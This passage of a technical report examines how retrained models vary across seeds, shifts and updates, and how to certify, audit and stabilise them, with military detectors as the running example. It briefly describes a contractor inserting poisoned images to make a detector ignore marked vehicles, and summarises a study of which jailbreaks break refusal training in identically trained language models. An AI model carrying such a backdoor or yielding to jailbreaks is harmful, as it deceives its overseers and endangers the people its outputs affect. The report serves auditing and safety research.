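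The two averages are close, at about two points each, but both are far larger than the 0.11 points among Google's ResNet-50 models on familiar photographs. Two datasets account for most of both averages. On Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital, the standard deviation was 6.4 points under shift and 5.2 without. On a poverty-mapping task scored by correlation, it was 0.06 in both settings, equivalent to 6 points. The other six datasets average about 0.9 points with or without a shift.

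Test-set noise can't explain the Camelyon17 figure. Independent errors on 10,000 images could produce a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, and the Camelyon17 test set is much larger. Training on data from several hospitals and validating on data from a different distribution evidently did not make this pipeline repeatable.

The closest task to finding vehicles is probably GlobalWheat, where a detector draws boxes around heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Its standard deviation across training runs was 1.9 points in new regions, compared with 0.3 or less for the original TNO vehicle detector. Both figures are rough because each comes from about three runs.

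### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

If a model's accuracy on familiar data tracked its accuracy on shifted data, a certifier could use the held-out test to predict performance in new conditions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They tested more than 3,000 models of many designs and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they stretched both scales near 0 and 100 percent, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 162 models that identify land use in satellite images, trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on later ones, the straight-line fit had an R² of 0.984.

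This is compatible with Jordan's finding that the two accuracies are almost unrelated across runs, because the models on the line ranged from poor to excellent, while Jordan's came from one pipeline and had nearly the same true accuracy on familiar data. Given a spread of 0.034 points on familiar data, one would expect roughly the same spread on sketches, but Jordan found 0.257 points. An engineer can use the line to choose between recipes and estimate the average result under shift, but it is almost no use for choosing between seeds.

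Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the models' accuracies do not fall on the line. On Camelyon17, models that were about 95 percent accurate on familiar hospitals scored from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on a new one. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove this variability, so the seed was only part of the cause. Their mathematical explanation of the line assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relation can fail, so it is less useful against an enemy who has captured a detector.

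Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found cases where accuracy on new data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, they retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 models, using ten seeds and ten training lengths for each. For most of the ten models, training the retrained versions longer slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they kept only one training length and plotted the versions of all ten models together. They also found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

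Poor labels can also reverse the relation. In experiments on a modified satellite-image dataset, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that when models had memorized wrong training labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse under shift. The usual positive relation held when training stopped earlier. This could matter for battlefield footage labeled in a hurry.

An average over shifted images can hide the reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on the original test set did worse. On photographs from a new wildlife camera, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about 1,000 of the images, roughly 16 percent. These images tended to be infrared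 or show partly hidden animals. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset with more than 70 percent of the images.

A search like this will find odd subsets by chance unless the researchers guard against it, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models they had not used to choose it. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The share of images in the reversed subset varied greatly, and was only about 6 percent in a test on sketches of objects. The models differed in design and settings as well as seed, so the results mainly concern the choice of recipe.

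*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, argues that the line appears in many benchmarks because their shifts leave misleading clues intact. If trucks stand on roads in both the training frames and the "shifted" frames, a model that relies on roads will do well on both, so the line would appear in exactly the tests that do not expose that reliance.

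A certifier can partly check whether the line applies. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line. On Camelyon17 and a wildlife-camera dataset, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a unit could make this check by running several detectors on new footage before anyone has drawn boxes on it. Because of the hidden subsets, a clear line would still be weak evidence of how well the detectors find trucks under netting.

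### The same average with different decisions

Google's ResNet-50 models were equally accurate but disagreed on individual images, an example of what *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity. This is the part of the Rashomon effect that matters most to the people in the images. In a longer CIFAR-10 experiment, with 128 passes through the training data, two of Jordan's networks disagreed on about 5.2 percent of the test images, or about 520 of 10,000. Their average accuracy hardly differs because one network's extra errors on some images roughly cancel the other's on different images.

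The calibration argument explains the size of this figure. If a share q of the models from a calibrated pipeline answer "truck", two randomly chosen models disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and one randomly chosen model is wrong with the same probability. A calibrated pipeline with 5 percent error should therefore produce models that disagree on about 5 percent of cases. The match is only approximate. Google's ResNet-50 models were wrong on about 24 percent of ImageNet images but disagreed on 16 percent.

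In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 medical image classifiers for each combination of task and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, statistical tests distinguished only two models from the best in their group. Such tests can miss real differences when test sets are small, and models within some ultrasound groups differed by up to 16 points in measured accuracy. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2 percent for blood cells to 50 percent for breast ultrasounds. These figures include images on which only one model dissented, so two particular models would disagree less often.

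More accurate models generally disagreed less. A larger network raised accuracy on the ultrasounds from 84.7 to 89.1 percent and the share of images with unanimous answers by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network hardly changed average accuracy, but about 5 percent of the images switched between unanimous and disputed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that random starting weights often lead to more disagreement. Using the same starting weights in every run may not be enough to prevent this, since Jordan found that in long training any single source of randomness produced about as much variation in scores as all sources combined.

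Most of these disagreements cancel out in a system that counts vehicles on a road over a day. They matter more in a weapon, which acts on one vehicle at a time. If a model trained with one seed labels a particular truck as military and a model trained with another labels it as civilian, the choice of seed could determine whether the people in the truck are attacked, even though the models' averages are equal.

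In a missile-warning system, nearly all test cases may be ordinary, so average accuracy barely measures how well a model detects a rare real attack. Two models could have the same score and differ on the one event the system exists to detect. Retraining also creates a problem for operators, who learn over time which objects their detector confuses. Engineers use the term "churn" for the share of cases on which a new model's answer differs from its predecessor's. High churn makes the operators' experience out of date even if the new model makes no more errors than the old one.

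Disagreement between models can be a useful warning. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and passing a case to a human expert when the models disagree. But they also found images that all 50 models got wrong, and comparing those models would not have flagged these images.

### How much variation would break a certificate

If true scores follow a normal distribution and an authority tolerates one model in a hundred failing, the pipeline's average must exceed the score that R requires by at least 2.33 standard deviations. The table applies this to several of the pipelines. The first four spreads are estimates of the spread in true accuracy, and the last three are calculated directly from test scores.

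| Pipeline and test | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Margin needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, familiar photographs | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet classifier, sketches | 0.257 | 0.6 |
| BERT-base, sentence pairs | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| BERT-large, sentence pairs | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| Wheat detector, new regions | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50, heavily pixelated photographs | 2.4 | 5.6 |
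| Tumor classifier, new hospital | 6.4 | 15 |

Variation between seeds is probably no obstacle to certifying a well-tuned pipeline for average accuracy on familiar data, because a margin of less than a point is easy to provide. A margin of about five points is harder to provide but may be possible if the requirement is modest. The tumor classifier averaged 70.3 percent accuracy in the new hospital, so a certifier could guarantee only about 55 percent, which is little better than guessing. That pipeline needs either a better training recipe or separate testing of each model it produces.

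The worst one percent of runs may be much worse than a normal distribution predicts, so these margins are least reliable for the runs that matter most to the certificate. They also cover only a change of seed, since none of these experiments updated the training data between runs.

A requirement about individual decisions is much harder to meet. Suppose R required a retrained model to give the same answer as its predecessor on 98 percent of familiar images. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks have almost identical accuracy but agree on about 95 percent of images, so nearly every new run would fail.

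## Making retrained models repeatable

Retraining a model with the same random seed usually produces a slightly different model, because the hardware rounds its sums differently from run to run and training magnifies the differences. Engineers can now eliminate this variation, with some trade-offs, but only when they retrain on the same data. If the data changes, they can at most keep the new model close to an earlier one, or to the average of many.

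### A change of one bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) looked for the smallest disturbance that still changes the outcome of training. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Jordan also used. First they varied the starting weights, the data order, the random alterations to images and the rounding in the graphics software, separately and together, running each case 100 times. Then they held all of these fixed and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

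Models trained with all the randomness switched on disagreed with each other on 10.7 percent of the test images, and models that differed at the start only by one-bit changes disagreed on 10.6 percent. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.26 points with all the randomness and 0.21 with the one-bit changes. Jordan's formula gives 0.22 points from test-set noise alone for a test of this size and difficulty, so the changed bit probably had almost no effect on how good a model was, although it did affect which images the model got wrong.

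The difference grows quickly. In one pair of runs, the accuracies were 0.18 points apart after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end, both models were right about 90 percent of the time. Each training step depends on all the current weights, so a slight difference in one weight leads to slight differences in nearly every weight after the next step, and these carry into the step after that. In a network with several layers, a change in an early layer also alters the input to every later one. In the same experiment, training remained stable for a model without hidden layers, and a one-bit change altered none of its answers, but adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

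In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues tested when during training this sensitivity occurs. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, nudged the copy's weights, and finished training both with identical data order and random choices. They then blended the two finished sets of weights in varying proportions. If the blends have a much higher error than either model, the two models have settled on separate solutions. At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to separate them. The same nudges had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training, and by the halfway point only a nudge about a tenth the size of the starting weights separated the models. The gap between the two models did not grow exponentially, as a simple theory of chaos would predict, and the researchers leave the reason open.

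Controlling only the first moments of training may not be enough to make retrained models repeatable. When Summers and Dinneen kept everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes and then allowed randomness, the final models varied almost as much as when randomness was present from the start. The two studies measured different things, and a single nudge is much milder than noise that continues to the end. New training data is more like the continuing noise, since it affects every later pass.

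### Rounding and hardware

A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value, so the order in which it adds values can change the total. If it keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they finish can vary. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 short training runs of a small network, which differed only in this way, produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

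In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues compared this rounding noise with the effect of the seed. They trained five ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with a fixed seed and ordinary software, and five with different seeds and software that always adds in the same order. Churn between pairs of models, as defined by Milani Fard and others in 2016, was 14.68 percent from rounding alone and 14.89 percent from the seeds alone. With both sources active, it was about the same or slightly higher. Fixing the seed while ignoring the hardware therefore barely reduces churn.

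The noise affected small groups most. On photographs of celebrities, the rate at which models missed a feature in men varied 4.6 times as much from run to run as the overall rate. Men with the feature made up 0.8 percent of the data, so part of this variation is chance error from a small sample. If a certain vehicle is rare in a detector's data, a military should still expect the detector's results on that vehicle to be the least repeatable.

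### Training that repeats bit for bit

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which forces the same order of operations on every run. It makes a run repeatable on one machine, but often not on a different model of processor. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, Gensyn, trained a language model of about 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits.

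To make retraining repeatable, the software runs every sum in one fixed order on all hardware, including sums that combine results from different machines. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, so the software imposes one convention. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so all of them must. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, not on which processor uses it. The order of the training text does not depend on the number of machines, so one computer can later replay the work of the whole cluster.

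The slowdown from making training repeatable varies greatly. Summers and Dinneen put it at about 15 percent for deterministic software. Zhuang and colleagues found almost none for one compact image network, while a test network with large filters took about seven and a half times as long on an older processor. Gensyn's training was about five times slower than ordinary optimized software on the same cluster. Partly for that reason, the company trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model, and Open-1B scores lower on standard tests. Fine-tuning can be made repeatable with much less slowdown. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning by outside contractors, reports that all 2,100 steps it checked on language models of 7 to 14 billion weights replayed exactly, with each step taking about 9 to 11 percent longer. A vehicle detector is far smaller than any of these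 models, so the extra time would probably be acceptable for a unit that retrains weekly.

Repeatable training mainly benefits the auditor. Gensyn published a digital fingerprint of the model's state at every step and a full copy of the weights at every hundredth step. An auditor can load a copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check that the fingerprints match. Many auditors can each check a few steps, so nobody has to repeat the whole run. If a contractor had added undeclared images, for instance to make the detector ignore vehicles with a certain marking, the fingerprints would not match. The auditor doesn't need the same type of hardware as the contractor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieves identical results on different types of graphics processor by having the trainer record how it rounded and the auditor round the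 same way.

This closes a gap in pipeline certification, since a certificate for one pipeline is useless if the model came from another. It could also stop a contractor from training models with fifty different seeds and delivering its favorite, provided that the authority chooses the seed and records the dataset before training starts. But a replay confirms only that the model was trained on the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues say that it does not remove a model's biases, and a detector trained on misplaced bounding boxes would still pass the audit.

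Repeating the training doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, because the finished model also rounds its calculations. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that made a language model give identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. The software initially cut the number of requests the system could handle by about 62 percent, and further work reduced that loss to about 34 percent.

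### Why new data defeats exact repetition

A military retrains a model because it has new footage, but repeating the training exactly can only reproduce the model it already had. With the seed and the arithmetic fixed, the data D fully determines the model h, and the authority can test whether h meets the requirement R. Adding last week's frames to D produces a different model. Since a one-bit change in one weight can alter a tenth of a classifier's answers, a few hundred new frames will presumably alter at least as many.

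Reusing a seed therefore offers no protection, because there is no reason to think that a seed that produced a detector that did well on snow with the March data will do so again with the April data. For the authority, the April model is another draw, and making the arithmetic exact does not make P(h meets R) any less uncertain.

### Holding a new model close to its predecessor

If the April model can't be identical to the March model, engineers can still try to make it behave similarly. Two measures describe how well they succeed. Churn counts every changed answer, including improvements. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse, so

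new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips

with each term as a share of all cases. A small rise in accuracy can therefore hide a great deal of change. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted two generations of Meta's Llama language model to a test of everyday understanding. Accuracy rose from 72.74 to 72.91 percent. Negative flips were 10.27 percent of the questions, so positive flips must have been 10.44 percent, and about a fifth of all questions changed between right and wrong.

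The simplest remedy is to start from the old weights instead of random ones. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. On two of their language tasks, however, the version of BERT with the longest pretraining was the least stable. Engineers can also blend the old and new weights after training. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), Schumann and others showed that this reduces negative flips while preserving the gains of the update. Blending should work only when the two models have not converged to separate solutions, because otherwise the blend is worse than both.

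Distillation works through the answers instead of the weights. The training code scores the new model partly against human labels and partly against the old model's outputs:

loss = (1 − λ) × error against labels + λ × difference from the old model

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training, and a higher λ keeps the new model closer to the old one. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) proved that this is equivalent to minimizing the error under an explicit limit on churn. A certifier can therefore set the limit and leave the engineers to find the λ that meets it. The method needs no extra computing once the model is in use.

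Other methods specifically target the new errors. Yan and colleagues, who introduced the negative flip rate in 2021, used the old model as a teacher to reduce such errors in image classifiers. Echterhoff and colleagues extended the idea to language models. They fine-tune the new model as usual, then train it further on the same data. Where it predicts the next word correctly, they keep its predictions close to those of the freshly fine-tuned version, and where it is wrong, they move them closer to the old model's. In the Llama update, negative flips fell from 10.27 to 6.10 percent, a drop of about 40 percent, and accuracy rose to 79.53 percent.

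Part of that drop follows from the higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer new ones. But new errors also fell as a share of all errors, from about 38 to 30 percent, so the model became more like its predecessor. The gains were much smaller when the update was a big improvement. For one pair of Microsoft's Phi models, negative flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.33 percent. On school mathematics, where the oldest Phi model was right only 3.4 percent of the time, imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy from 30 to 27 percent and barely reduced the flips.

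No method removes negative flips entirely, and *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) found that doing so was impossible in practice when training a single model, even on small datasets. Reducing them can also make a model worse at learning what it was retrained for, such as recognizing a new enemy vehicle. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies classifiers that gain new categories, warns that protecting the old categories from negative flips can leave the new ones poorly learned.

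Published updates of language models show how much a model's answers can change when nobody controls for it. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On a broad test of knowledge, each new version got wrong between 25 and 29 percent of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, even in one pair whose average scores were within a point. The old models were right on less than half of the questions, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On school mathematics, where one old model was right about nine times in ten, its successor got only 2.6 percent of the previously correct questions wrong. All five updates changed the training recipe as well as the data, so these figures are a poor guide to a routine retraining.

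Sheng and Lu also tried keeping the old model as a backup and sending it the 10% of cases that looked most likely to have flipped. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of three trials, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one had right. No warning sign worked best for every task and every pair of models.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble runs several models on each input and averages their outputs. Errors that depend on the seed tend to cancel, so two ensembles from the same pipeline resemble each other more than two single models do. The table gives Summers and Dinneen's results on CIFAR-10.

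| System | Training cost | Images on which two such systems disagree | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1× | 10.7% | 0.26 |
| 2 models | 2× | 6.9% | 0.19 |
| 5 models | 5× | 4.1% | 0.12 |
| 10 models | 10× | 2.9% | 0.11 |
| 20 models | 20× | 2.0% | 0.11 |
| 5 snapshots from one run | 1× | 6.1% | 0.19 |

Meeting a requirement that two successive systems agree on 98 percent of familiar images would take an ensemble of about 20 models with this pipeline, even without new data. The last row shows a version that takes no more computing to train than a single model. It saves the model at five points in one training run and averages the copies' predictions. Like any ensemble of five, it needs about five times the computing for every image, which is hard to provide on a small drone. Engineers can avoid the extra computing by training one model to imitate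 the ensemble, as Yan and colleagues did.

Ensembles also help an evaluator examine how new data changed a retrained system. If averaging has removed most of the seed's effect, the remaining difference between the March and April systems comes mainly from the new data. But averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as relying on roads to find trucks.

### Operators who know the old model's mistakes

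Echterhoff and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Gagan Bansal and others, warn that an update can upset a user's sense of what the model can do. Even a more accurate model could then make the user and model perform worse as a team.

Suppose an operator reviews 100 vehicles, 90 in the open and 10 under trees. The old detector identifies every vehicle in the open correctly and every one under trees wrongly. The operator has learned this, so he ignores the detector under trees and gets 9 of those 10 right by eye. Together they get 99 right. The new detector is right about all 10 under trees but wrong about 6 in the open, which raises its own accuracy from 90 to 94 percent. If the operator keeps his old habits, together they get 84 right in the open and 9 under trees, or 93 in all. The operator could learn the new pattern by seeing the new detector's mistakes, but a unit that retrains its detector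 every week may never give operators enough time to do so.

Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that when a new model can't be right, it is better for it to repeat the old model's mistake than to make a different one. This makes sense for a writing assistant. In a weapon, repeating the mistake keeps a known fault in service, although a known fault may be safer than an unknown one.

### What a new model inherits

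Low churn gives a certifier something definite. Any case that the old model got right and the new one answers identically is still right, so on the same set of cases

old error − churn ≤ new error ≤ old error + churn

If the March detector misjudged 6 percent of the vehicles in a snowy test and the April detector gives a different answer on 2 percent of them, April's error is at most 8 percent. Measuring this disagreement, called churn, requires no labels, so a unit could calculate the limit on the day training ends. To find the exact error, people only need to check the vehicles on which the two models differ. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) notes that companies already label such disagreements by hand and that the work is costly, which is a reason to keep churn low. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024)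 shows that engineers can also estimate churn before an update by examining how much equally good models for a task disagree.

Measuring churn, the share of cases on which two models disagree, is a form of per-model testing, though it takes little effort. A limit on churn holds only for the footage used to measure it, and two detectors that agree on familiar roads may differ in snow. The limit also loosens with each retraining. After ten updates with 2 percent churn each, the current detector could differ from the last fully tested one on as many as 20 percent of cases, so testers should always compare a new detector with the fully tested one, not just with the previous version.

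The left side of the inequality limits how much retraining can improve the detector. With 2 percent churn, the April detector must still misjudge at least 4 percent of the vehicles, however good the new data is. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method may also pass on the old model's biases, a risk they did not test. If the March detector misses striped trucks and the training code rewards the April detector for giving the same answers, the April detector will learn to miss them too. Engineers can apply the penalty only to familiar frames and leave the model free to change on the new ones, but only for faults they already know about.

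## Language models trained twice on the same data

Engineers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Post-training is shorter and adapts the base model, for example to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining takes far more computing, so an organization that retrains often will want to repeat only post-training. Whether a certificate could cover this practice depends on which stage makes retrained models differ. In a 2026 experiment with 150 models, pretraining caused most of the differences in which requests the models refused. In earlier experiments with BERT, most of the disagreement between retrained models came from the last stage.

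### From BERT to PolyPythias

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On the held-out test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

The researchers then stress-tested the models on grammar. A model can do well on ordinary sentence pairs by predicting that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. That shortcut fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. Every run started from the same base model, so fine-tuning alone produced this range.

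In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) varied the earlier stage by pretraining BERT 25 times with different seeds. They wanted to separate claims about one trained model from claims about the training procedure. Per-model testing supports the first kind of claim, while certifying a pipeline requires the second. The original BERT, for which thousands of papers had reported results, did better than all 25 new models on one test and worse than them on another, though differences in the training setup may explain part of this. On sentence pairs where the same-words shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

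Sellam and colleagues also warn against considering only one source of chance. In one comparison of two training procedures, the difference looked statistically significant when they allowed only for the choice of seeds, but not when they also allowed for the small number of test examples.

BERT fills in missing words, whereas the models in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) generate text. The study used ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally consistent from run to run, but individual answers varied. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular answers, that would mean two models chose the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

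Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both among the ten at the largest size. They were also the only runs in which the training error suddenly jumped, so checking the training log before release could have caught them. But an authority that examined only one or two runs at that size could easily have concluded that the pipeline was stable.

### An experiment with 150 models

None of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained in the same way refuse the same requests. They started with public base models of 1 billion weights, pretrained on 25 data recipes, which are ways of selecting and filtering text. Each recipe had three base models with different pretraining seeds. The researchers gave each base model the same safety post-training twice, changing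 only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then gave each model 3,212 prompts that it should refuse, repeating each prompt 20 times, and an automatic judge recorded the refusals.

Comparing retrained models requires repeated answers because the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random. One unchanged model may therefore refuse a request on the first attempt and answer it on the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this in four models of 7 to 12 billion weights, using 876 harmful requests and 20 answers to each. The answers were generated at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got a different kind of response at least once, such as an answer instead of a refusal. Even at temperature zero, where the software always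 picks the most likely word, the result changed for 5 to 12 percent of requests, probably because of rounding in the hardware and inconsistent judging.

This randomness can look like an effect of retraining, although it has nothing to do with training. At the highest temperature Larsen tested, a single answer from one of the models matched the verdict from repeated answers only 90.3 percent of the time. An evaluator who compared the March and April models using one answer from each would mistake some of this randomness for a difference between the models.

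Twenty answers reduce the noise but don't eliminate it. If a model's true refusal rate on a prompt is 70 percent, the rate over 20 answers will typically be off by about 10 points, so even two identical models would not show a perfect correlation. Chang and colleagues correct for this with a method that Spearman published in 1904. They split each model's answers to a prompt into two halves and calculate how closely the refusal rates in the two halves correlate across all prompts. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of answers is

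ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

corrected r = measured r / √(ρₐ ρ_b)

Suppose the halves correlate at 0.90 for both models. The reliability is then about 0.95, and correcting for it raises a measured correlation of 0.77 to 0.81. A corrected value of 1 would mean the two models' refusal rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt.

The table gives the averages. The last column covers the prompts that one model should have refused but answered at least nine times in ten, and shows how often the other model did the same.

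| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Failures repeated by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one model's refusal rates that the other's can account for. It was about 97 percent for models with a shared base model, 66 percent for those that shared only a recipe, and 61 percent for those that shared neither. A new pretraining run therefore made a large difference, and changing the data as well added little. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one recipe with different safety data, the gap between sharing a base model and sharing only the recipe was almost unchanged.

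These figures also show considerable similarity between runs. On the tenth of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only about 7 percent less often. Many of the difficult prompts were difficult for all the models, which differed mostly in the order of difficulty. The researchers could sort some of the prompts into 91 types. The type with the most failures was the same for both models in 67 percent of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27 percent of pairs that shared just a data recipe. A safety team that used one model to decide which weakness to fix first could easily choose the wrong weakness for the next model.

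### Rerunning the same seed

A supplier that repeats pretraining with the same seed may still get a different base model. Chang and colleagues retrained one of their base models twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. After post-training, models from the original run and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average. For that data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between models with a shared base model. Repeating the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the similarity lost when pretraining used different seeds.

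Hardware rounding had again made the runs diverge. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun and the original was 94 percent of the distance between two models with different seeds. Giving models only the same starting weights, or only the same data order, had no detectable effect on the refusals.

A certificate for post-training therefore has to identify the base model by its weights, because the seed, code and data do not identify it uniquely unless the supplier uses bit-for-bit repeatable training like Gensyn's.

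A model's pattern of refusals can also show which base model it came from. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 base models and looked for the closest match in refusals among the models trained with the other post-training seed. The closest match always had the same base model. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, this was still true 98 percent of the time. An authority could use this test to check whether a contractor had replaced the approved base model, although the researchers tried it with only one post-training recipe.

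### How often models fail and where

The correlations describe which prompts models fail on. How often they fail depends much more on the data. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variation in overall failure rates to the data recipe, 32 percent to the base model within a recipe and 19 percent to the post-training seed. These shares are rough, since the 95 percent interval for the recipe's share runs from 12 to 70 percent. Still, a developer who picks better data can probably lower the failure rate without being able to predict which failures will remain.

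A single model gives a poor estimate of even the overall failure rate. One model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points. When two recipes were compared using one model from each, their order was the reverse of that found with the full set of models in 23.4 percent of cases.

This figure gives a rough idea of the margin a certificate would need. If the post-training seed causes 19 of the 51 percentage points of variation that the recipe doesn't explain, repeating only post-training would produce a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. An authority that tolerates one failing model in a hundred would then need the average to clear the requirement by about 5 points if the base model stayed fixed, compared with 8 if it also changed. Fixing the base model helps in meeting a limit on the overall failure rate, but it helps far more in meeting a requirement about particular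 prompts.

The automatic judge is a weakness of the experiment. It missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8 percent, which the researchers lowered to 27.8 percent after checking a sample. Models with the same base model write very similar answers, so the judge might make the same mistakes on them and exaggerate their similarity. To check, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. The correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a base model by the researchers' labels, and 0.203 higher by the judge's. The 95 percent interval for the researchers' figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is less certain.

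All the models also came from one family and had the same kind of post-training. At 1 billion weights, they were much smaller than the models most people use. For one of the recipes, the gap between shared and separate base models was slightly larger in smaller models (0.204 at 150 million weights and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at 1 billion), but three sizes are too few to show a trend.

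### Which stage matters more

Earlier experiments with BERT suggest the opposite. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT models of five sizes, using ten seeds for each size, and fine-tuned each model five times. The table shows how often two models gave different answers about sentence pairs, along with the corresponding MultiBERTs results.

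| Models and test | Same base model, new fine-tuning seed | New seeds in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, smallest BERT, ordinary pairs | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues, largest BERT, ordinary pairs | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Sellam and colleagues, ordinary pairs | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Sellam and colleagues, pairs where the shortcut fails | 11.7% | 18.1% |

In every row, a new fine-tuning seed alone produced most of the disagreement. For the largest BERT it produced about 85 percent of it. Zhong and colleagues also split each size's average error into a part common to all runs and the variance that each stage adds. For the largest model, the result was

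0.161 = 0.111 (common error) + 0.007 (pretraining) + 0.043 (fine-tuning)

Across tasks and sizes, fine-tuning added two to eight times as much variance as pretraining.

One likely reason for the opposite results is that the last-stage seed controlled different things. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, as is usual when fine-tuning BERT, a new output layer started with random weights that depended on the seed. In the refusal experiment, the post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. The measurements also differed. Zhong and colleagues compared single answers, so a tiny change in a model could flip its answer when two answers scored almost equally. Chang and colleagues compared refusal rates over 20 answers and removed the sampling noise, so such small changes affected their results much less.

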